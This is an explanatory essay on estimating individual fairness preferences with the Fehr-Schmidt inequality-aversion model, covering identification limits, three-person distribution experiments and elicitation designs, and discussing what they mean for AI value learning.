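# Estimating individual fairness preferences from choices for use in value learning

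## Inequality aversion, choice data and value learning

Inequality aversion is a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to make payoffs more equal. Economists estimate its strength in each person from their choices between divisions of money. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses between receiving 10 while a stranger receives 2, and both receiving 7. Researchers in artificial intelligence similarly try to infer from people's behaviour what they want, so that a machine can act on it, and the economists' method gives them a small and unusually exact case to work with.

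Consider a choice between $7 each and $10 for the chooser with $2 for a stranger. Choosing the equal split could reflect a dislike of being ahead, since the chooser gives up $3 to close an $8 gap. But the stranger also gains $5, so someone who ignores gaps and values a stranger's dollar at more than 60 cents of their own would make the same choice. Taking the $10 could reflect indifference to the stranger, a dislike of inequality too weak to justify giving up $3, or a preference for being ahead. An observer can infer something definite from a choice only after assuming a form for the chooser's utility function, and even then the choice only puts a bound on a parameter of that function.

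### The Fehr-Schmidt model

The most cited form comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. Let xᵢ be the chooser's payoff and xⱼ the other person's. The chooser's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The first term is the chooser's own money. The second subtracts α for every unit by which the other person is ahead, and the third subtracts β for every unit by which the chooser is ahead. Each is zero in the opposite case. The parameter α is the chooser's disadvantage aversion, often called envy, and β is their advantage aversion, often called guilt, although the formula doesn't specify either emotion. Because own money has a weight of one, α and β measure how much of their own payoff a person would give up to make the corresponding gap one unit smaller.

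A chooser with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5 values the unequal option at 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 and the equal one at 7, so they share. With β = 0.25, the unequal option would be worth 8, and they would take it. The chooser is indifferent at β = 0.375, so under this model the choice shows only whether a person's β is above or below that value. It gives no information about α, because neither option puts the chooser behind. If the unequal option were reversed, so that the chooser got 2 and the stranger 10, a chooser with α = 0.8 would have a utility of 2 − 0.8 × 8 = −4.4 and would prefer that both got nothing.

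Fehr and Schmidt required α to be at least as large as β, and β to be at least 0 and less than 1. The first restriction reflects the idea that being behind hurts more than being ahead, for which they cited an earlier experiment in which subjects ranked divisions of money. They kept β below 1 because higher values seemed implausible. A person with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person, and at β = 1 they would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a better-off person's payoff by 1.25 dollars, and they thought bargaining experiments showed some people doing about that.

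Fehr and Schmidt set the lower bound on β at zero even though they believed that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make their β negative. They left these people out because they hardly change the equilibrium in the games under study. That is a fair reason when modelling markets and bargaining, but a poor one when trying to learn what a particular person values, since that person may be one of those left out. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) found that published estimates often violate Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions.

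With n people the chooser compares themselves with each of the others in turn, and the formula averages the gaps:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ / (n − 1)) Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ / (n − 1)) Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over everyone except i. Dividing by n − 1 keeps inequality from weighing more simply because the group is larger. If our chooser has 10 while two others have 2 and 12, their utility is 10 − 0.8 × 2/2 − 0.5 × 8/2 = 7.2. The gap of 10 between the other two does not enter. Fehr and Schmidt called this inequity aversion "self-centered", and it has a strange consequence. A person with nothing, watching two others divide 10, is indifferent between a split of 5 and 5 and a split of 9 and 1, because the gaps to themselves add up to 10 either way. The model describes how people feel about their own place in a distribution. It leaves out any view they may have of how others should fare relative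 to each other.

### Two games and a choice rule

The opening example is a small dictator game, in which one person chooses how payoffs are divided and the other has no say. In the classic version, the dictator splits a fixed sum. Giving away one unit lowers the dictator's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so the model predicts that people give half if their β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Real dictators give about 20 percent on average, according to Fehr and Charness's review of the field, *Social Preferences* (2024). In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, about 60 percent of subjects gave something between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt conceded that their straight-line formula fails here and suggested a curved one, the first of many alternatives.

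In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. Under the Fehr-Schmidt model, a responder offered a share s of less than half gets utility s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and zero from rejecting, and so accepts only if s is at least α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a fifth of the sum when α = 1/3 and three tenths when α = 0.75, and it never reaches a half. The lowest offer a person will accept can therefore be used to estimate α, provided the model correctly describes why they reject lower ones.

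Proposers' preferences are harder to infer because an offer depends on both their β and their guess about responders' α. Fehr and Charness put the responder's typical share at about 40 percent, twice what dictators give, and part of the difference must come from fear of rejection. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that, against the responders they assumed, even an entirely selfish proposer does best by offering about a third.

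A further complication is that people do not always choose the option to which the formula gives the higher value. Estimation needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities, and the usual one is the logit rule, also called softmax. For options A and B it is

P(A) = exp(U(A)/τ) / [exp(U(A)/τ) + exp(U(B)/τ)]

where τ is a scale parameter, sometimes called the temperature. A small τ means that the better option nearly always wins, and a very large one means that the person might as well toss a coin. For the chooser with β = 0.5, whose utilities were 6 and 7, the rule gives the equal split a probability of 73 percent at τ = 1 and 98 percent at τ = 0.25. Whatever the utility function fails to explain ends up in τ as choice noise.

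The rule also makes a single choice weaker evidence of a person's preferences. At τ = 1, a person with β = 0.25 still picks the equal split 27 percent of the time, so seeing it picked once favours β = 0.5 over β = 0.25 by a factor of only about 2.7. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, use this kind of inference to model how people judge one another. The observer starts with a probability distribution over another person's parameters and, after each choice, reweights it by how probable each parameter value made that choice.

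### Fairness as a problem for value learning

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argued that a system has to learn these goals because nobody can write them down completely. For example, telling a very capable system to cure cancer doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. He cites computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising some variables will often push the ones its objective omits to extreme values. Other people's payoffs could easily be among the omitted variables. A system that has learned how much its user likes money, but nothing about how the user regards other people's shares, will give those shares no weight.

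One established technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from recorded behaviour by assuming that the behaviour was optimal for it. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so researchers have added criteria for choosing among them, which Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) review in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A related technique learns from pairwise comparisons, which is the form the dictator choice already has. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues model a person's value system as a set of weights on several separately measured values. The Fehr-Schmidt utility has the same form, with weights on own payoff and the two gaps.

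Following earlier work, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe value learning as identifying the values that matter in a situation, estimating how each person weighs them, and then combining those weights across people. The economists' version skips the first step. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that what matters is a person's own payoff and two payoff gaps, so any conclusion drawn from α and β depends on that list being right.

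AI researchers have also used the formula to get artificial agents to cooperate. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) applied it to agents that had to share resources over time, tried a range of values, and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Those values helped the agents cooperate, but they are not estimates of anyone's preferences, so a system meant to serve a person would have no reason to adopt them.

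An average from human data would not be a suitable default either, because people differ so much. Fehr and Charness conclude that a large majority have social preferences of some kind and a minority are predominantly selfish, and Nunnari and Pozzi find that estimates vary widely across both individuals and studies. A single default would therefore overstate or understate inequality aversion for a great many users.

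As the 7-each choice showed, different motives can lead to the same choice. Rejections in the ultimatum game are the best-studied instance. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, note that other researchers have attributed them to spite, reciprocity, inequity aversion, fairness, anger and frustration. Their own model combines a Fehr-Schmidt utility with a moral concern about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In this model, people reject positive offers only if they dislike having less than the other player, and the moral concern makes mildly spiteful people more demanding. When they estimated the model on existing experimental data, it predicted two kinds of people who reject low offers, one that would give nothing as a dictator and one that would give away a substantial share. A system that observed only the rejections could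 not distinguish between them.

Two parameters can represent that difference, since the two kinds may have a similar α and very different β. They can't represent anger or reciprocity, because the Fehr-Schmidt utility is an outcome-based preference, which depends only on who ends up with what and not on how it came about. Fehr and Schmidt knew that intentions matter and left them out to keep the model tractable. Suppose a person refuses 2 out of 12 because they are angry at the proposer for such an insulting offer. The fitted α would be above 0.25, and a machine acting on that estimate would also refuse the 2 on their behalf when a lottery had set the division and there was nobody to be angry with.

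### Three uses of a fitted model

How much this matters depends on what the fitted numbers are for. Prediction is the least demanding use. *General Social Agents* (2025) tuned AI agents on self-interest, efficiency and inequity aversion so that their answers in a set of dictator games would match those of human subjects. Untuned agents had picked the same option in nearly every game, while people were more evenly divided. For such work, a model is adequate if it gets the choices right in the situations where it will be used, even if it is wrong about the motives behind them. It should also reproduce the noise, so if a person takes the unequal option 27 percent of the time, the model should give that option a 27 percent probability.

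Choosing on a person's behalf is different from predicting their choices, as the noise shows. If the 27 percent are mistakes, a delegate should take the equal split every time. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that a system that imitates people can at best match them, whereas one that has learned what they care about could do better for them than they do for themselves. According to the discussion below the essay, this requires a good model of people's mistakes. The logit rule is a very crude one, because it treats every departure from the formula as error, even when the person cared about something the formula omits. So a delegate needs to understand people's reasons as well as predict their choices, especially when it faces choices unlike the ones it learned from.

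An AI that represents a person using estimates of their fairness preferences also needs that person's consent. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied people who could get AI help in a multiparty negotiation, including from a delegate that made proposals for them. It tentatively suggests that users may care more about losing control than about the money a delegate would gain them. Accurate values of α and β would not show whether a person is willing to give up that control.

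No single person's data can settle how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Averaging, the obvious method, can select an option that most of them would reject. Fehr and Schmidt's rough population distribution, which they chose to fit ultimatum offers, has 30 percent of people with β = 0, 30 percent with 0.25 and 40 percent with 0.6, for a mean of 0.315. If these people can either take 10 and leave a stranger with nothing or have 7 each, those with β above 0.3 will share. Someone with the mean β would therefore share, but 60 percent of the population would keep the 10.

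Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, argue that a simple aggregate describes a society poorly and propose describing it by the value systems of its different groups. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the same approach, with people who share an understanding of each value but weigh the values differently. Grouping preserves the disagreement, but someone still has to decide how much each group counts when there is one decision to make. A model for making that decision must make people's numbers comparable, but α and β are measured in each person's own money, which may be worth far more to one person than to another. The model must also cover what people think about divisions in which they have no share, which the self-centered formula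 leaves out.

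## What choices between payoffs can and cannot separate

With only two people involved, the Fehr-Schmidt formula is simpler than it looks. Write x for the chooser's payoff and y for the other person's. When the chooser is ahead, only the β term is active, and x − β(x − y) rearranges to

U = (1 − β)x + βy

When the chooser is behind, x − α(y − x) becomes

U = (1 + α)x − αy

Once the gaps drop out, utility is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, with one pair of weights when the chooser is ahead and another when the chooser is behind. Each pair of weights gives an exchange rate between the payoffs. As long as the change doesn't reverse who is ahead, a chooser who is ahead will pay up to β/(1 − β) dollars to make the other person one dollar richer, and a chooser who is behind will pay up to α/(1 + α) dollars to make the other person one dollar poorer. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, those limits are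 one dollar when ahead and 44 cents when behind.

In the earlier choice between $7 each and a $10–$2 split, the thresholds for sharing were a β of 0.375 and valuing each of the stranger's dollars at 60 cents of one's own. These are equivalent, since 0.375/0.625 is 0.6. When the chooser has more than the stranger, a dislike of being ahead and a plain concern for the stranger's money are the same function up to scale.

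Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2016), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, report their results as prices of this kind. They sorted students in Zurich into three groups by their choices. Strong altruists, about 40 percent, would pay 86 cents to raise the other person's payoff by a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind. Moderate altruists, about half, would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, β is about 0.46 for strong altruists and 0.13 for moderate altruists, and α is slightly below zero for both.

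The remaining tenth would supposedly pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone better off. That price implies an α of about 3.5, but the choices in the experiment could only identify values up to 3. An error in converting α to a price would explain the mismatch. If α is 0.44, dividing it by 1 − α gives 78 cents, but the correct divisor, 1 + α, gives about 30 cents.

### One function, several motives

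A second well-known model, from Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, is the same function as Fehr and Schmidt's for two people. It puts a weight ρ on the other person's payoff when the chooser is ahead and a weight σ when the chooser is behind, with the rest of the weight on the chooser's own payoff. Comparing this with the two formulas above gives ρ = β and σ = −α, so no choice between two-person payoffs could favour one model over the other. The disagreement is about which parameter values people have. Charness and Rabin concluded from their experiments that people care more about raising everyone's payoff, especially that of people with little, than about reducing differences. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, that means a positive β and a negative α.

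Researchers infer motives from the signs of α and β. If both are positive, the chooser wants the other person to have more when the chooser is ahead and less when the chooser is behind, which is inequality aversion. If α is positive and β is negative, the chooser wants the other person to have less in either position, which is usually called spite. If α is negative and β is positive, the chooser wants the other person to have more in either position. Bruhin and colleagues call this altruism, while Nunnari and Pozzi call it a concern for efficiency, which in this literature means the sum of payoffs. Someone with α = −0.5 and β = 0.5 gives both payoffs equal weight and so maximises their sum. If both parameters are negative, the chooser likes gaps in either direction. Nunnari and Pozzi call this inequality seeking, and Bruhin and colleagues call it quite implausible.

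Anyone who pools published estimates has to check each paper's sign convention, because some papers, including that of Bruhin and colleagues, define α with the opposite sign. Even after the signs are aligned, 57 of the 145 estimates of α that Nunnari and Pozzi collected (about 40 percent) are zero or negative, so "envy" does not describe them.

### Why a linear model cannot tell altruism from inequality aversion

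The obvious way to find out whether someone cares about the other person's money or about the gap is to give each motive its own term:

U = Vx + Wy − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

Here V is the weight on the chooser's own payoff and W the weight on the other person's payoff for its own sake. The Fehr-Schmidt model is the case V = 1 and W = 0. Choices can't determine all four numbers, however many and varied they are.

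Adding any number c to V and β and subtracting it from W and α leaves the utility of every pair of payoffs unchanged. When the chooser is ahead, the weight on their own payoff is (V + c) − (β + c) = V − β, and the weight on the other person's payoff is (W − c) + (β + c) = W + β. When the chooser is behind, the weights are V + α and W − α, and c cancels from both again. When the payoffs are equal, utility is (V + W) times the common payoff, and c cancels there too. The choice probabilities under the logit rule are therefore also the same for every value of c.

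Economists call a parameter identified if no other value would produce the same choices, however many they observe. None of these four parameters is identified. The table shows three versions of the chooser with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, and the utility each assigns to three divisions. Each division lists the chooser's payoff first.

| c | V | W | α | β | (10, 2) | (7, 7) | (2, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
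| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 7 | −4.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 6 | 7 | −4.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.3 | 6 | 7 | −4.4 |

No choice between two-person payoffs can distinguish the three people in the table, although their motives have little in common. The person in the top row dislikes gaps in both directions and has no other interest in the stranger's money. The person in the middle row values the stranger's money as much as their own, doesn't mind being ahead, and hates being behind. The person in the bottom row wishes the stranger ill and doesn't mind being behind, but dislikes being ahead so much that they share anyway.

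Splitting the inequality term into separate parts for being ahead and being behind does not solve this problem, although Stanley and colleagues claim in a footnote that it does. They correctly show that V and W can absorb a single term, α(x − y). They then argue that no rescaling of V and W can recover the split term, and so α and β are independently identified. But although V and W cannot absorb a change in α alone, they can absorb a rise in β that comes with an equal fall in α.

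Once the scale is fixed, the split identifies the sum α + β, which measures how much less the chooser values the other person's payoff when behind than when ahead. The sum is zero for someone who values it equally in both positions, so a positive sum is evidence that relative position matters to the chooser. The researcher has to assume how the sum divides between α and β. Fehr and Schmidt do so by setting W to zero. The researcher could instead set α equal to β or use a statistical penalty that favours small parameters, but each assumption selects a different row of a table like the one above.

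Curvature can make the terms distinguishable. In the model that Stanley and colleagues prefer, the terms have exponents, so a straight-line shift no longer cancels. But this depends on the assumed shape of the curves. Suppose utility is any function of x, plus any function of y, plus any function of the gap, x − y. Adding cx to the first, subtracting cy from the second, and subtracting c(x − y) from the third leaves the total unchanged. Exponents prevent this only because a power curve plus a straight line is no longer a pure power curve.

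For example, suppose a person pays 20 cents to give the other person a dollar when barely ahead, and 60 cents when far ahead. If the harm from a gap grows with its square, tiny gaps do almost no harm, so the 20 cents must be altruism. If the harm also has a straight-line part, inequality aversion could explain both payments. If the same person also pays 20 cents when barely behind, altruism is the more plausible explanation, because otherwise they would have to dislike being ahead and enjoy being behind. But further choices between payoffs would not confirm that judgement. When Stanley and colleagues ran simulations to test whether their method could recover known parameters, it recovered the exponents on own payoff and on the gaps least accurately. Separating altruism from inequality aversion therefore depends on the least accurate estimates.

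The algebra also undermines one of Stanley and colleagues' checks. They found that people were more averse to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. To check that the exponents had not produced this result, they compared two linear agents, an envious one with α = 0.75 and β = 0.25 and a guilt-heavy one with the values swapped, over a grid of V and W values. The guilt-heavy agent fitted people's choices better where V was high and W was low, which is where most participants' estimates lay.

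But the two agents' functions differ only by a shift of c = 0.5. The guilt-heavy agent with the sample's average weights, about 0.68 for V and 0.05 for W, makes exactly the same choices as an envious agent with weights of 0.18 and 0.55. The comparison therefore cannot show that guilt is the stronger motive, and the finding still depends on the exponents.

### What dividing a fixed sum hides

Classic dictator games reveal even less because the total is fixed. If the total is S, then y is S − x, and the four-parameter utility of a dictator who is ahead becomes (V − W − 2β)x plus a constant. The dictator keeps everything if V is greater than W + 2β, and moves towards an even split if V is smaller. With V = 1, the dictator is indifferent if β = 0.5 and W = 0 (no altruism), but also if W = 1 and β = 0 (no aversion to being ahead). Stanley and colleagues point out that with a fixed total, giving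 to the other person is the same act as reducing the gap. Concern for the total can't affect the choice either, because the total is the same whatever the dictator does.

Allowing for curved utility functions does not help separate altruism from a dislike of unequal payoffs if the total is fixed. Let x be the dictator's payoff and y the other person's. A dictator who gives away 20 out of 100, which is close to the average, could be an altruist with utility √x + ½√y or someone who cares about their own payoff and the gap, with utility x − (x − y)²/240. With the total fixed, the amount the dictator keeps determines both the gap and the other person's payoff, so one can describe any pattern of giving in terms of either.

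Doubling the sum to 200 separates these two people. The altruist still gives a fifth, which is now 40. The other still gives until the gap shrinks to 60, which now means giving 70. Changing the price of giving, so that each dollar the dictator gives up is worth more or less than a dollar to the recipient, also reveals β itself in the linear model, instead of only whether β is above or below one half. But β in that sense is just an exchange rate, and the shift by c still applies to it.

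### What a third person adds

Choices between two-person payoffs also cannot separate inequality aversion from concern for whoever has least. If the chooser gets x and the other person gets y, the smaller payoff is x − max(x − y, 0), the chooser's payoff minus any amount by which they are ahead. A person who maximises their own payoff plus the smaller of the two therefore makes the same choices as a Fehr-Schmidt chooser with α = 0 and β = 0.5. With three people, the lowest payoff and the gaps between the chooser's payoff and the others' can move in different directions, so choices can separate the two motives.

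Suppose that the chooser gets 5 either way, and the other two get either 12 and 4 or 7 and 3. The first option has the larger total, 21 against 15, and the worst-off person gets 4 instead of 3. In fact nobody is worse off under it. A Fehr-Schmidt chooser averages the gaps, which gives

U(12, 4) = 5 − 3.5α − 0.5β

U(7, 3) = 5 − α − β

and prefers the second option whenever 5α is greater than β. Under Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions, which keep α from falling below β, anyone who is inequality-averse at all would take 5 from the richer person and 1 from the poorer one in order to be less far behind the richer one.

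Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, used this logic to test whether people care about gaps between payoffs, the total payoff or the lowest payoff (a maximin preference). Their subjects were 586 students in introductory economics lectures in Berlin, over three sessions. Each student made one choice between three allocations of money to three people, as if they were "person 2", and learned only afterwards which of the three roles they had. The table shows five of the games, with payoffs in German marks. In each game, allocation A has the largest total.

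| Game | Person 2 gets | Others get under A | Under B | Under C | Highest minimum | Fehr-Schmidt choice | Chose A / B / C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation F | 5.6 | 8.2, 4.6 | 8.8, 3.6 | 9.4, 2.6 | A | A | 84 / 10 / 6 |
| Taxation E | 6.4 | 9.4, 2.6 | 8.4, 3.2 | 7.4, 3.8 | C | C | 40 / 24 / 37 |
| Envy | 8 | 16, 5 | 13, 3 | 10, 1 | A | C | 70 / 27 / 3 |
| Poor | 4 | 14, 5 | 11, 6 | 8, 7 | equal | C | 60 / 7 / 33 |
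| Rich | 12 | 11, 2 | 8, 3 | 5, 4 | C | A | 27 / 20 / 53 |

In the taxation games, the Fehr-Schmidt choice was by far the most common when it also had the largest total payoff, but only 37 percent of subjects made it when it didn't. In the envy game, which has the structure of the example above, one subject in 30 made the Fehr-Schmidt choice. Engelmann and Strobel also ran a version in which person 2 got 7 under A and 9 under C. Even a purely selfish person should choose C in that version, but 77 percent chose A, giving up 22 percent of their own payoff so that the others could have more.

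These results are hard to reconcile with inequality aversion, but not necessarily with the Fehr-Schmidt formula. Under the formula, a person prefers A to C in the envy game if 3α is less than 2β, and in the poor game if α is negative. Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions on α and β rule out both conditions for anyone who dislikes inequality. Without the restrictions, the formula can fit a choice of A in either game, as Engelmann and Strobel acknowledge for the envy game in a footnote. The people who chose A in the poor game would then count as altruists or efficiency seekers.

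The rich game is a bigger problem for the formula. Moving from A to C takes 6 marks from one of the others and gives 2 to the poorest person, so the chooser's combined lead over them grows from 11 to 15. With any positive β, the formula predicts A. It can account for C only if β is negative, which means the chooser enjoys being ahead, yet nine of the ten subjects who mentioned fairness in their written explanations chose C. Giving larger gaps disproportionate weight doesn't easily fix this. Even if the harm grew with the cube of the gap, the formula would still favor B over C.

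A user with α = 0 and β = 0.5 ranks every two-person division the same way as a user who maximises the sum of their own payoff and the lowest payoff in the group. They disagree in the rich game, where the first user has utilities of 9.25 for A and 8.25 for C and would pick A, while the second has utilities of 14 and 16 and would pick C. A machine that learned only from two-person choices could therefore predict the wrong choice in the rich game, and more two-person data would not reveal the error.

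To compare the motives, Engelmann and Strobel pooled the choices and fitted a logit model with terms for the total, the lowest payoff, the chooser's own payoff and the two kinds of gap. They had the same identification problem, because the shift by c works for each pair of people and so still works when there are three. The two gap terms, the total and the chooser's own payoff are collinear, so any three of them determine the fourth.

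One of their solutions was to give both kinds of gap the same weight, which measures the sum α + β, exactly what the data can identify. When the model included the lowest payoff, this combined gap term had almost no effect, and a one-unit reduction in inequality multiplied the odds of choosing an option by 1.007. When they left the lowest payoff out, the figure rose to 1.35 and became highly significant. Gaps seemed to matter only because they were a proxy for concern about the lowest payoff, which that model omitted.

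A model based on the total, the lowest payoff and self-interest doesn't explain all the choices either. In the poor game, the chooser has the lowest payoff under every allocation, so anyone who puts any weight on the total should choose A, but a third of subjects chose C. Subjects also didn't know their role when they chose, which might have made them more attentive to the others' payoffs. When Engelmann and Strobel repeated two of the games with roles known in advance, the number of choices for the largest total fell by a sixth, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

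The main objection was to the choice of subjects. In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) argued that the results came partly from using students of economics and business, who had chosen a field that values efficiency and learn in their first semester that it is desirable. They found a much weaker preference for efficiency among non-economists. Their October 2004 draft had made the stronger claim that the result relies on this effect. Engelmann and Strobel ran their sessions in the first weeks of introductory courses, so the students' choice of field is a better explanation than what they had been taught. Bolton and Ockenfels, whose rival theory of fairness the experiments had also tested, published a reply too, and Engelmann and Strobel (2006) responded.

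The choice of subjects affects how common each motive appears to be, but not which motives a given set of payoffs can separate. A bigger limitation for learning what one person values is that each subject chose only once. The pooled model describes an average subject and treats every difference between people as noise. It cannot show whether the same people would protect the poorest person in the rich game and maximise the total in the poor game, or whether different people account for the two results.

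## Designing choices that reveal each parameter

Estimating one person's α and β takes several choices by that person, whereas each of Engelmann and Strobel's students made only one. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, each choice has a tipping point, usually a value of α or β at which the person would be indifferent, and their answer shows which side of it they are on. Designing the experiment mostly means deciding where these tipping points should fall.

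### Ultimatum thresholds

Under the Fehr-Schmidt model, the smallest share s that a responder will accept is α/(1 + 2α), as shown earlier. Solving for α gives

α = s/(1 − 2s)

As s approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes more sensitive to small changes in s. The last column below uses the price from the previous section, α/(1 + α), which is what the person would pay to reduce a better-off person's payoff by one dollar.

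| Smallest share accepted | α | α if the share is one point higher | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 43 cents |
| 0.40 | 2 | 2.28 | 67 cents |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 5.75 | 82 cents |

An error of one percentage point has little effect on α at 0.30 but moves it by more than one unit at 0.45. The large change at 0.45 is partly due to the scale of α, since the same error moves the price only from 82 to 85 cents. Every α from 4.5 to infinity corresponds to a price between 82 cents and a dollar, so people with large values of α would make much the same choices, which makes those values hard to tell apart.

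The standard procedure comes from Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*. Before seeing an offer, each responder said which of the 21 whole-dollar divisions of $20 they would accept. If the lowest acceptable offer is $3, α is between 0.13 and 0.21. If it is $9, α is between 2 and 4.5. To get a single estimate, Blanco and colleagues put the indifference point halfway between the highest rejected offer and the lowest accepted one.

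Someone who rejects $9 and accepts $10 has an α of at least 4.5, but the game sets no upper bound. Eight of the 61 people in the analysis chose this way, and Blanco and colleagues assigned them all 4.5. This didn't affect their own tests, which used only the ranking of subjects, but it matters to anyone who uses the average. Nunnari and Pozzi report an average α of 1.18 for this experiment, and those eight people account for half of it. Assigning them 9 instead would have raised the average to about 1.77. Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter (2015) repeated the procedure in *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools* and found an α of 4.5 or more among 7 percent of students in Nottingham, 17 percent of American online workers and 24 percent of students in Izmir.

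Responders' choices also don't show whether α is negative or zero. A responder with a negative α is glad for the proposer to have the money and so accepts every offer, as does a responder with an α of zero. Blanco and colleagues recorded zero for the nine people who rejected nothing, but noted that some of them might have negative values. This is a serious gap because so many published estimates of α are zero or negative. A rejection may also be a response to an unkind proposer, which has nothing to do with α.

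Seven people also turned down offers of more than half, which would imply a β above 1, but only two of them had a β that high on the separate measure described below. Blanco and colleagues discounted these answers as inconsequential, since hardly anyone would expect to receive such an offer. A long list of hypothetical offers gives full information only if the person thinks each answer might count.

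### Lists for advantage aversion

For β, Blanco and colleagues modified the dictator game. The dictator faces 21 choices between (20, 0), where they get $20 and the other person nothing, and an equal division (x, x), with x rising from 0 to 20. The unequal option is worth 20 − 20β and the equal one x, so at the point of indifference

β = 1 − x/20

A person who keeps the $20 when x is 13 and takes the equal division when x is 14 has a β between 0.30 and 0.35. Each step in the list changes the implied β by 0.05, so the estimate is equally precise throughout. An ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below one half, so it can't distinguish a β of 0.05 from one of 0.45.

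Here too, a choice at either end of the list bounds the parameter on only one side. Six of the 61 people took (20, 0) even over (20, 20), although letting the other person have $20 would have cost them nothing. Their β may well be negative, but it was recorded as zero. Beranek and colleagues also used a measure that allowed negative values. They asked their subjects how satisfied they would be with various divisions in imaginary disputes, and fitted the same kind of utility function to the ratings. Between 24 and 35 percent of each group had a negative value, meaning they said they liked being ahead. The subjects had no money at stake in their ratings, so the true share could be lower, but it is unlikely to be zero.

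Fehr and Schmidt had instead inferred β from proposers' offers in the ultimatum game. Blanco and colleagues show that this method can be very unreliable. Against the responders in their experiment, a proposer who cared only about money would have earned about $9.00 on average by offering $6 or $7, $9.60 by offering $8 or $9, and $10 by offering half. A selfish proposer who correctly guessed these averages would therefore offer half, as would a proposer with a high β. Proposers did make different offers, but the expected earnings were so close that slightly different attitudes to risk could explain the variation as easily as different values of β.

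Both lists require the person to switch only once. For example, someone who prefers (7, 7) to (20, 0) should also prefer (8, 8) to (20, 0). Of the original 72 subjects, 11 broke this rule in at least one list, and Blanco and colleagues excluded them. Excluding them is defensible when studying a population, but a system that has to serve one of those 11 people would still need to estimate that person's preferences.

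### Menus without a second player

An experimenter can remove the proposer and keep the payoffs, so that one person chooses between fixed divisions and the other receives the resulting share. Nunnari and Pozzi found such tasks under several names, including choice menus, inequality lists and random ultimatum games. Menus that offer a choice between equality and a larger total payoff are now the most common source of estimates for both parameters.

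Suppose one option gives both people e and the other gives the chooser m and the other person y. If y is larger than m, the chooser is indifferent at

α = (m − e)/(y − m)

and if y is smaller than m, at

β = (m − e)/(m − y)

Both values are negative when m is below e. A person who chooses 9 for themselves and 13 for a stranger over 10 each gives up 1 to put the stranger ahead, so their α must be below −0.25. Menus can therefore measure negative values that the ultimatum game does not reveal.

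*The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach* (Kerschbamer, 2015) bases its equality equivalence test on a menu of this kind. The test is designed to work without a formula for utility. It assumes that a person can rank all divisions consistently and without sudden jumps, prefers more money for themselves if the other person's payoff stays the same, and prefers a larger equal division to a smaller one. It also assumes that the person's attitude to the other's payoff (wanting it to be higher, wanting it to be lower, or not caring) can change only where the two payoffs are equal. With three possible attitudes when ahead and three when behind, there are nine possible types.

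In principle, four choices are enough to classify someone. Each is between €10 for both people and an unequal option, written as (own payoff, other's payoff). Someone who prefers (9.90, 13) will pay 10 cents to help a person who is ahead. Someone who turns down even (10.10, 13) will give up 10 cents to hold that person back. Someone who turns down the first and accepts the second is neutral to within 10 cents. Two similar choices in which the other person gets €7 reveal the chooser's attitude when ahead.

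Longer lists also measure how strong the attitudes are. Kerschbamer tested a ten-choice version on students in Innsbruck, comparing (10, 10) with options that gave the chooser between 8 and 12. If we assume the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the tipping points are as follows.

| Chooser's payoff in the unequal option | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α at indifference, other person gets 13 | −0.4 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
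| β at indifference, other person gets 7 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Of the 96 people who made choices, four switched more than once or in the wrong direction. Among the other 92, two thirds made choices consistent with altruism, about a quarter with inequality aversion, and fewer than 7 percent with spite. Ninety-five percent were at least as generous when ahead as when behind.

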